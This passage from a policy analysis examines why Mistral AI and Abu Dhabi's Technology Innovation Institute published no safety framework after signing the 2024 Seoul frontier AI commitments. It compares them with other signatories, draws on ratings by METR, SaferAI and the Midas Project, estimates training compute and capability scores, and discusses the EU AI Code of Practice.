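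G42's customers may also have mattered. G42 sells computing services, while TII lets people download its models free of charge, and a business customer may want to see a supplier's safety policy before signing a contract. It is unknown whether any of G42's customers asked for one. TII's models were also offered commercially. Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement's *ATRC x TAMM* describes AI71, a company built on Falcon that offered organisations and governments versions they could host themselves. Those customers would have had similar reasons to ask for a safety policy.

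The documented help from METR and SaferAI is perhaps the most useful difference to know about, because it shows that an Abu Dhabi developer could get expert assistance in time for the deadline. There is no record of whether TII looked for any.

### Which explanations carry over from Mistral

TII's researchers expressed some views similar to Mensch's. In 2023, before the Seoul commitments existed, Almazrouei and colleagues argued that opening models would bring in a wider community and "improve the safety and reliability of large language models". They also left guardrails to whoever deploys the model, much as Mensch did. They did not offer these views as a reason to go without a framework.

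Open release may explain TII's lack of a published framework better than it explains Mistral's, because Mistral kept some of its best models closed. The main Falcon models that TII released before the summit were all downloadable. But Meta's framework covered open release, and TII has not said that openness kept it from publishing one.

No statement from TII expressing doubts about severe risk, as Mensch did, has come to light. At the signing, Aaraj described safety as central to the technology's development. TII also releases open models, but that does not show that it shares Mensch's doubts.

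There is also no evidence that TII lacked the money. Its budget is unknown, but an institute that could train a model on thousands of chips could probably have paid for a short document and a few tests.

TII does not appear to have said before the summit that it was relying on the EU's AI Act in place of the Seoul promise, so that explanation would also need evidence. The Act can apply to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, but it is not the law in Abu Dhabi.

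It is easier to argue that TII was far from the frontier, because it had moved to models that run on a laptop. But in November 2023 its researchers had claimed a place among the world's top three, and six months later TII signed commitments for frontier developers. If it later concluded that its models were no longer at the frontier, it could have said so in a brief statement.

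## Who had published by February 2025, and how the gaps were received

Of the twenty signatories, twelve had published a safety framework by the deadline, IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and six had published nothing. The six were Mistral, TII, the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, and the American company Inflection AI.

### The twenty signatories

METR, which has compared the published frameworks several times, reported in August 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had detailed policies when they signed at Seoul. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine signatories had therefore published their first framework since Seoul, most of them within days of the Paris summit. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that meant to meet it to publish, but in December 2025 METR still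 counted the same twelve.

METR also checked each framework for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, accountability and a policy on updates. The last column of the table shows how many each framework contained in March 2025.

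| Signatory | What it published | When | Elements, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Before Seoul | 9 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Before Seoul | 9 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Probably before February 2025 | 7 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Probably before February 2025 | 5 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | 8 |
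| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By the Paris summit | 9 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | 3 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Probably February 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | 8 |
| xAI | Draft Risk Management Framework | Draft of 20 February 2025 | 5 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | 3 |
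| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance | By March 2025 | Not compared |
| Samsung Electronics | Framework for on-device AI | By March 2025 | Not compared |
| Mistral AI | Nothing by December 2025 | | |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing by December 2025 | | |
| Zhipu AI | Nothing by December 2025 | | |
| Inflection AI | Nothing by December 2025 | | |
| 01.AI | Nothing by December 2025 | | |
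| MiniMax | Nothing by December 2025 | | |

Some of these dates are approximate. METR's *Published company policies* gives a date for Anthropic's first version, but for several others the best evidence is a date in a file name or the company's place in METR's list, which appears to be in order of publication. The copy of xAI's draft METR linked to is dated ten days after the summit opened, but there may have been an earlier draft. The element counts also call for some caution, because METR had advised G42 on the framework it later found to contain all nine elements.

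Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, but only three of the nine from other countries did: Naver, G42 and Cohere. None of the three Chinese companies did. Open release is also common among the six non-American companies that published nothing. MLex described 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models, and Zhipu, Mistral and TII are known for open-weight ones. Both patterns have exceptions, since G42 is based outside the United States and Meta releases open-weight models, yet both companies published frameworks. The table covers only twenty companies and the two patterns overlap heavily, so it can't show whether home country or release policy mattered more.

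IBM and Samsung are useful comparisons because neither was plausibly a frontier developer. In March 2025, METR mentioned their documents in a footnote as similar ones that responded to the Seoul commitments. But in its later list, METR describes IBM as having summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework as limited to on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product. Despite these faults, both companies published some response to the commitments they had signed, which Mistral and TII could also have done.

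### How low the bar was

A company could count as having published a framework even if the framework was not thorough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, the French nonprofit that had also advised G42. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

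Signatories had explicitly promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but this was one of the weakest areas, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Companies tended to write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

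Cohere's framework shows how little a signatory could publish and still appear on the lists. METR found that it concentrated on risks to Cohere's business customers, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. In March 2025 it contained three of the nine elements: security for weights, accountability and a policy on updates. It had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting a model, although these were among the main parts of the Seoul promise. By December METR also credited it with a fourth element, safeguards on deployment.

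These tests are harsh. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation, and a company could reasonably reply that nobody yet knows how to quantify the risk of an AI-assisted attack. But the 54% figure is harder to dismiss, because it includes only what at least one AI developer had already put in writing.

The study did not cover Mistral or TII because they had no document to score. Applying the method to them would produce a zero, but that score would not show how they tested their models. The researchers looked for written commitments, and they warn that these may not match what a company does. Mistral could in principle have tested its models more carefully than Cohere did without having a framework.

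The scores weaken the idea that the promise was too demanding for a smaller developer, since METR and SaferAI both counted a document that scored 8%.

The same scores also weaken the complaint against Mistral and TII. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were generally too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. If so, two more documents of average quality would have added little to what the public knew about the risks. They would have been useful mainly as a record to check later versions against. The researchers found several cases of companies weakening their commitments without a clear justification.

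### Early comment and the first ratings

Doubts about whether anyone would check the promises appeared almost as soon as the companies made them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was mostly enthusiastic. It said the commitments might be the best possible short of every company adopting one specific policy, and it welcomed Mistral, TII and a Chinese company as signatories. But it also observed that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them.

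SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, four months before the deadline. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that SaferAI's researchers graded six companies on how they searched their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risks. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", while xAI scored zero. TII was not among the six.

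SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that xAI had scored badly because it had published almost nothing about risk management, and he hoped it would do so within six months. He thought the ratings might press companies to improve. By the following March, Meta had a framework and xAI had a draft, so Mistral was the only one of the three lowest-rated companies with neither. The ratings may have had nothing to do with this, since Meta and xAI had also promised at Seoul to publish. Still, Mistral had received a public warning in a widely read magazine four months before the Paris summit.

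### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The most direct criticism came from the Midas Project, which built a website called the Seoul Commitment Tracker to grade the sixteen original signatories. It graded each company on the quality of its written commitments and, where evidence existed, on how well it had carried them out. The Midas Project described the grades as one opinionated view and asked readers not to take them too seriously.

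The Midas Project summarised the results in a press release on 19 February 2025. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six companies received an F. The project named Meta, Mistral and xAI among the ten companies that had not fully kept the promise. Even the companies with better grades had vague thresholds that left out important risks, though many of the frameworks addressed biological weapons and cyberattacks. Tyler Johnston, the project's executive director, said the time had come "for each of the signatories to follow through."

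The release did not mention TII or give Mistral's grade, but other figures make both companies' grades fairly easy to guess. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, says the tracker showed six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short. On METR's list, ten of the original sixteen companies have a framework. Of the other six, Mistral, TII, Zhipu and Inflection have nothing, and IBM and Samsung have something narrower. These are probably the same six that the tracker showed falling short, in which case Mistral and TII both received an F.

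The tracker was stricter than METR's list, because a company could publish a framework and still not fulfill the whole promise. This is why METR counted ten original signatories that had published, while the tracker lists only six companies as having kept their promise. By either measure, Mistral and TII had not done what they promised.

Neither developer seems to have replied to the tracker. Mistral did respond to a later assessment, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, telling Axios that the index penalised open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

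### What governments said

The British government kept the official list of signatories. When it added the last four names, just before the Paris summit, MLex asked the technology ministry for comment and got no reply. Two of the four, MiniMax and 01.AI, had still published no framework by December, so Britain evidently did not ask companies for one before adding their names.

That summer, members of parliament asked the ministry several written questions about the commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, gave nearly the same answer each time. In *Google*, her 2 July reply to a question about Google's compliance, Clark (2025) wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She added that the AI Security Institute, formerly Britain's AI Safety Institute, was discussing the frameworks with all major developers.

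Another member had asked what the government was doing to make sure that all signatories kept their promises. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered on 7 July with only the same two sentences. She did not acknowledge that some signatories had published no framework. The institute may have raised the matter with Mistral in private, since it had helped to test one of the company's models. It is unclear whether TII counted as a "major developer" in these discussions.

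There is no known comment from the French, South Korean or UAE governments on the missing frameworks in English-language sources. This is weak evidence that they said nothing, because a French minister would be more likely to discuss Mistral in the French press, and an Emirati official might raise TII's obligations privately. English-language newspapers do not seem to have run a story about either developer's missing framework.

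### Google, which had a framework

Google was treated very differently in 2025. It had published its framework before the Seoul summit and revised it since, and the framework included all nine elements METR looked for. But in March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's safety tests.

In April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described the missing card as an apparent breach of several promises, including the Seoul pledge of "public transparency" about how a company carries out its commitments. Fortune also asked whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes for testing. Google had submitted earlier models to the British institute. It did not address the question in its statement.

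The pressure continued after Google had released more information. On 29 August, Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments. PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, had organised the letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). It was addressed to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and complained of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Its supporters came from several parties and included the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti, who said that safety commitments without transparency were meaningless.

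Google had done most of what it promised, unlike Mistral and TII. Its critics complained about late and incomplete reporting on one model, while Mistral and TII had never published the document that such reporting was supposed to follow. One could argue that the lawmakers were right to focus on Google because its models are more capable and far more people use them, so its failures matter more. Google was also a natural target for a British campaign because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a chief executive whom members of parliament could summon or embarrass. Still, apparently none of the 60 lawmakers who objected to Google's breach made a similar public complaint about Mistral or TII.

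### Why the response was so muted

The Paris summit was a poor occasion for checking which companies had published frameworks. France called it an AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its Bletchley meeting an AI Safety Summit. On the eve of the opening, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. The leaders' declaration was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and Britain did not sign it. In March, Clark (2025) explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that the British government had wanted a text that balanced opportunity with security, but could not agree to every part of the final one.

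France was trying to attract investors, so it also had an obvious interest in not embarrassing Mistral, its best-known AI company, though there is no evidence that this influenced what French officials said. The agenda may explain why nobody raised the missing frameworks during the two-day summit, but critics were still citing the Seoul commitments in April and August, and by then they were criticizing Google.

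Attention to larger developers explains more, particularly for TII. The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in *Major AI Companies Have Significant Safety Gaps* (2024) and eight in a later assessment, which covers the Seoul promise in *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). Neither group included Mistral or TII. Both included Zhipu, which had also published nothing, and the second added DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had never signed the Seoul commitments. The institute evidently chose developers for their importance rather than for what they had promised.

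SaferAI had graded Mistral, and the Midas Project had singled it out. TII received much less attention. It appeared in the lists of signatories, but almost the only comment on it was the forum post that welcomed its signature.

It is also easier to criticise a document than the lack of one. Google's critics could quote its promise and name a model released without the report that should have accompanied it. SaferAI's researchers could criticise Cohere's framework at length, and they ranked Cohere last, but their results do not include Mistral or TII. In 2025, a weak framework may have been a greater risk to a developer's reputation than no framework.

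An official monitor would have removed that advantage. There was none, so the counting was left to small nonprofits with no power to demand an answer. METR listed the documents without grading them and stated that a listing was not an endorsement. The Midas Project did grade them, and when ITU reported on compliance, it cited the Midas tracker instead of any government's figures. The lack of an official monitor is probably the most important of the possible reasons for the muted response, because the others depended on it. A body assigned to check all twenty organizations would have reached TII eventually, regardless of press coverage or how little there was to read.

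## How far the two developers stood from the frontier at the deadline

The Seoul commitments covered only frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. One could argue that neither Mistral nor TII had such a model by February 2025, so neither owed a safety framework yet. Neither developer appears to have publicly explained why it had no framework, so this may not have been their reason.

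The first premise is correct, but a developer without a frontier model may still have had something to publish. In AGORA's copy of the text, the signatories undertake to develop "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly and to demonstrate in a framework "how they have achieved this". The word "their" suggests that each signatory had such models or meant to build them. A document about what a developer has achieved also covers the months before the deadline. If Mistral built a frontier model in the summer of 2024, it still had something to demonstrate even if rivals had overtaken that model by the winter.

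### Estimating training compute

The Seoul text does not define the frontier numerically. A convenient threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs the strictest rules. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 models above that threshold by mid-2025.

When a developer does not report its training compute, outsiders can often estimate it with a simple rule:

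training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, each pass counts towards the total.

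TII trained Falcon 180B, its largest model, with 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little over a third of the yardstick. Epoch's database, *Compute-intensive models*, checks this figure against the 43,500 petaflop-days of computing that TII reported using, which also convert to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The largest Falcon 3 model takes two steps, because TII did not train it from scratch. According to Hugging Face's *Falcon3*, TII first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. It then enlarged that model to 10 billion parameters by duplicating some of its layers, and trained the result on 2 trillion more:

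6 × (7 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × (10 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the yardstick and less than a fifth of what TII had used to train Falcon 180B more than a year earlier.

Mistral Large 2 is harder to place because Mistral disclosed its parameter count, 123 billion, but not how many tokens it was trained on. Epoch estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the 10^25 yardstick. It based this on the computing cluster that Mistral may have used, the likely increase in scale over the first Mistral Large, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch rates the estimate "Likely", meaning that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The range therefore runs from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model could be well above or well below the yardstick.

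Under the six-times rule, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 13.6 trillion training tokens. TII used 14 trillion for a much smaller model that year, and Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out the day before Mistral Large 2. So Mistral probably passed 10^25 FLOP if it trained on as much text as the others did. But Epoch's central figure would require about 29 trillion tokens, almost twice what Meta used, and Mistral may well have used fewer.

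Epoch estimates that the first Mistral Large was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. The estimate assumes that training cost €20 million, but the reported cost was under €20 million, so this figure may also be too high.

### Where the models stood in February 2025

Compute measures the input to a model's training. To measure the resulting capabilities, Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table of the index over time and are for the last version of each model before the Paris summit, whereas the compute estimates are for the first version. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score at the time of the summit, 142.7. By June 2026, the highest score in the same table was 162.5.

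| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | No estimate | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 5.2 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google | Probably above 10^25 | 135.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6 × 10^25 | 134.3 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | 130.8 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
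| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | 128.8 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 6 × 10^24 | 123.9 |
| Falcon 180B | TII | 3.8 × 10^24 | 111.7 |
| Falcon 2 11B | TII | 3.6 × 10^23 | 109.1 |
| Falcon 3 10B | TII | 7 × 10^23 | No score |

Mistral was 14 points behind o1. Epoch found that the leading score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, Mistral was about a year behind. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Mistral did not yet have one of its own.

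The comparison changes if it is made at the date of signing instead of the deadline. When Mistral signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the best model in Epoch's table was GPT-4o, which scored 128.8. Mistral Large 2 matched that score with its November update, but by then the frontier had advanced. The Seoul definition does not specify which of the two dates counts.

Read literally, the definition would also have exempted companies not generally seen as laggards. Anthropic's best model at the time of the summit was eight points behind o1. Meta's was level with Mistral's, so a gap large enough to exempt Mistral would also have exempted Meta. Both Anthropic and Meta had published frameworks.

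The leading models were also about to get much larger. xAI released Grok-3 a week after the summit, and Epoch estimates that its training used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 20 times the central estimate for Mistral Large 2 and 650 times the figure for Falcon 3.

### Where compute misleads

A developer could use well under 10^25 FLOP and still reach the frontier, especially if it started from a strong model. The clearest case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not signed at Seoul. It trained R1 with about half of 10^25 FLOP, yet only OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher in February 2025. It built R1 by training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, further to reason. According to Epoch's database, the extra training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than TII used for Falcon 3, and the score rose from 133.1 to 139.7.

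The six-times rule can also give badly wrong results for models like DeepSeek's V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The rule works only with the smaller number. Using the total would overestimate V3's compute by a factor of 18 and put it far above the yardstick.

Some models above the yardstick were not at the frontier either. Epoch's list includes one that the oil company Saudi Aramco trained partly on 90 years of its own records.

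Epoch estimated the training compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, because their developers disclosed too little for a direct calculation. The high estimates are therefore not independent evidence of high ability. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 relies partly on the same reasoning. The estimates for Falcon 180B and Llama 3.1 405B are more reliable, because TII and Meta published the number of parameters and training tokens.

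### Mistral advertised a model level with the leaders

Mistral's own descriptions make it hard to argue that the company had no frontier model. When it announced Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, two months after signing, it wrote that the model "performs on par with leading models such as GPT-4o", in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Mistral AI's documentation, *Mistral Large 2.0*, describes the model as competing with much larger state-of-the-art models. Mensch did call it "a new frontier", but "in terms of performance-to-cost ratio", according to Maginative's *Mistral AI Unveils Mistral Large 2*.

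Companies exaggerate in announcements, but independent results mostly support this one. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* ranks the model fourth of the 68 it was tracking at the time of release. Its results beside those of two leading rivals were:

| Benchmark | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49% | 49% | 54% |
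| Hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) | 45% | 51% | 52% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 80% | 84% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead of Mistral Large 2 on all three tests, so a strict reader could still say that Mistral's model never matched the most advanced ones. But if Mistral relied on that distinction, it would need to explain why fourth place was not close enough, and it had told customers, roughly, that the model did match them.

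Mistral's position then slipped quickly. By the summit, Epoch's table had 22 models that scored higher than Mistral's November update, counting separate versions of the same model, though some were ahead by only a fraction of a point. Mistral could fairly have said in February 2025 that it was no longer near the frontier. That would have been a reason to publish a modest framework, or to explain why it no longer thought one necessary. But it would not account for the months after July 2024, when Mistral was selling a model it compared to GPT-4o and was supposed to be writing a plan for such models.

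### TII had stopped competing at the frontier

The argument is much stronger for TII. When it announced its Falcon 3 models, which are small enough to run on a laptop, TII claimed first place only among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

Falcon 3's small size alone does not show that it was far behind the frontier. Five days before its release, Microsoft introduced Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, just outside the size group in which TII claimed to lead. Epoch gives Phi-4 a score of 131.0, higher than Mistral Large 2's. Epoch's table has no score for Falcon 3, but its compute, TII's modest claims and the results of earlier Falcon models all suggest that it was a long way behind the leaders.

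Even Falcon 180B was probably outside the world's top three models, although Almazrouei and colleagues ranked it among them. Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* ranks it sixth of the 23 models tracked at its release in September 2023. In the table of scores over time, it is 14 points below GPT-4, which was then six months old. Mistral 7B came out three weeks after Falcon 180B with about a twenty-fifth of the parameters. The two have almost identical scores in that table, although Epoch's page on Falcon 180B puts Mistral 7B four points lower.

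But TII was already far behind when it signed. It had released its newest model, Falcon 2, twelve days earlier. Epoch AI's *Falcon 2 11B* ranks that model 33rd of 61 at release, with a score almost 20 points below that of GPT-4o, which came out the same week. Either TII thought a promise about frontier models applied to developers in its position, or it expected the promise to require nothing of it for the time being. The second is possible, but then TII gave the public a misleading impression by signing.

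TII's hardware also suggests that it could have built something larger. It trained the main Falcon 3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips. Each can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, and Epoch estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the maximum. At that rate, the same chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in roughly four to six months. TII may not have had the chips for that long, and a large training run needs more than chips. Still, TII was close enough to that scale that a plan for future models would have had some practical use.

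### Developers further behind that published

If distance from the frontier explained who published a safety framework, the companies that published should be the ones with the largest models. As a rough test, the table below sorts the signatories by whether they had a model on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP before the summit, and by whether METR counts them as having published a framework. It leaves out IBM and Samsung, which published something narrower.

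| | Model above 10^25 FLOP | No model on Epoch's list |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax, TII |

The table does not support the idea that scale decided which companies published a safety framework. Half of the companies that published one had a model above the yardstick, and so did half of those that did not. But 18 companies are too few to prove much, and some are hard to classify. Inflection's models are almost exactly at the yardstick, and Epoch could not rule out that 22 further models were above it.

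Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Cohere are the most useful comparisons for TII. Both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, neither had a model on the list, and both published safety frameworks, though thin ones. Magic, an American start-up, published a fuller framework, but probably before it joined the signatories, so the Seoul deadline may not have prompted it.

Amazon is the best comparison for Mistral. Amazon's strongest model, Nova Pro, scored five points below Mistral Large 2, and Epoch's speculative estimate of Nova Pro's training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Amazon still published a fairly complete framework. It had far more money than Mistral and could expect to train much larger models soon, which may be why it took the promise seriously. But Mistral also said it intended to compete at the frontier.

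These cases show that a developer could be behind the frontier and still publish a framework, but they don't show what Mistral or TII believed. Either might have sincerely thought that the promise did not yet apply to it, while Naver and Cohere might have read the same text more strictly or wanted good publicity.

### METR's example for developers behind the frontier

METR's template for developers in this position, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, has no date, so it does not prove that help was available in time. It refers to a Carnegie paper from December 2024, so METR finished it at most two months before the summit and possibly after it. METR also describes its templates as illustrative, not as recommendations.

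The materials for such a document existed by the deadline. METR had published its comparison of existing frameworks in August 2024. Two of the tests that the template suggests, LAB-Bench for practical biology and Cybench for hacking, also appeared that summer.

METR's template shows how little a developer behind the frontier would have to do at first. The developer treats a model as safe from catastrophic risks if it meets three conditions:

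- It scores below a chosen level on general benchmarks, set for example at the frontier of early 2024.
- It does substantially worse than the leading models of that time, and than human experts, on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The developer publishes the scores with each release. It also forecasts how much training compute would take a future model over the limits, and discusses the results with an outside auditor every three to six months. When a model fails any of the conditions, the developer has to start more thorough testing and be ready to halt development.

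The template leaves the exact limits blank, but its example of early 2024 is enough to distinguish Mistral from TII. Epoch's highest score at the end of April 2024 was 127.6, for a version of GPT-4. Mistral Large 2 scored 127.5 that July and 128.8 in November, so Mistral would have reached the limit within months of signing and had to begin the thorough tests. TII's Falcon models would probably all have stayed below the limit, so its framework could have been a page of limits, a table of benchmark results and a promise to reassess before training anything much larger.

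## The EU Code of Practice and whether it replaced the Seoul promise

While the Seoul signatories were supposed to be writing their safety frameworks, the European Union was preparing binding rules on many of the same risks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can do so. Mistral signed the Code in July 2025, five months after the Seoul frameworks were due. That timing weakens the argument that EU law had replaced Mistral's Seoul promise and made a separate framework unnecessary. Mistral does not appear to have made this argument publicly.

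### What was in force at the deadline

The EU AI Act has taken effect in stages since August 2024, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists when developers' duties begin.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
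| 21 May 2024 | Mistral and TII sign the Seoul commitments |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The Act's bans on certain AI practices take effect |
| 10 and 11 February 2025 | Paris summit, with the Code still in its second draft |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the Code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released general-purpose models |
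| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |

The final Code came out exactly five months after the Paris summit opened, and the AI Office could not enforce the rules for another year. Mistral released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, so even if that model's training compute was above the Act's threshold, the company has until August 2027, the last date in the table, to bring it into compliance. That is two and a half years after the Paris summit, by which Mistral had promised to publish a framework.

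In February 2025 Mistral could read the Act and an unfinished Code. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that significant updates were likely and that unchanged passages were not necessarily settled, because the drafters might not have got to them yet. The Code did change in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which contained no key performance indicators and said none should be expected in the final text. The third draft had two commitments for all developers of general-purpose models and sixteen more for developers of the most advanced ones.

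So Mistral had a fair reason to delay writing a framework designed to satisfy EU law. But the Seoul text was looser and called for developers to revise their approaches, so Mistral could have published a few pages by February and expanded them once the Code was final. Mensch was already discussing the Act in public the month Mistral signed at Seoul. If the company expected the Act to replace a published framework, it could have said so then.

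Other companies that expected to face the same law published safety frameworks anyway. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories also signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and, for the safety chapter only, xAI. By March 2025, seven of them had published a safety framework, at least in draft, IBM had published something narrower, and Mistral had published nothing. Amazon and Cohere are the most telling cases because they published their first frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, when the Code was still unsettled. Meta published a framework and then refused to sign the Code.

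### Lobbying, delay and signature

Mistral did not act as if it were waiting for EU law to replace the Seoul promise. In 2023 it lobbied on the Act's planned rules for foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models. If lawmakers regulated uses instead of models, as Mensch wanted, they would have little reason to require a safety framework for a model.

In July 2025 Mistral joined other European companies in calling for a delay to the Act. Its undated policy playbook, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, also argues for this kind of delay, proposing that new rules should not apply until the standards and guidelines that explain them are available. The argument has some merit, since developers had only 23 days between the Code's final text and the start of their duties.

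The playbook also asks the EU to define the thresholds for systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models, and to exempt companies from a requirement if they already meet an equivalent one under another regulation. The exemption resembles the argument that nobody should have to write two frameworks, but it concerns overlapping EU laws, and the Seoul promise was voluntary and not part of EU law.

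Mistral signed the Code that same month. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that it was one of the first 26 or so companies to sign, and that Meta had refused because it thought the Code restricted innovation. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission offered signatories simpler compliance and more predictable enforcement, and said it would concentrate on whether they were following the Code. Mistral may have signed for other reasons.

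Mistral could consistently call for a delay to the Act and sign the Code, since a company can dislike a law and still choose the easiest way to comply. The call for a delay is harder to reconcile with the idea that Mistral had been relying on the Act to fulfil its Seoul promise, because delaying the rules on general-purpose models would also have delayed the framework that was supposed to replace the one Mistral had not published.

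### Whom the safety chapter binds

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can therefore sign the Code without having to write a framework. The Commission's list of signatories includes small European firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA alongside Google and OpenAI. Mistral accepted all three chapters, but the safety chapter requires it to write a framework only if it has, or is about to have, a systemic-risk model.

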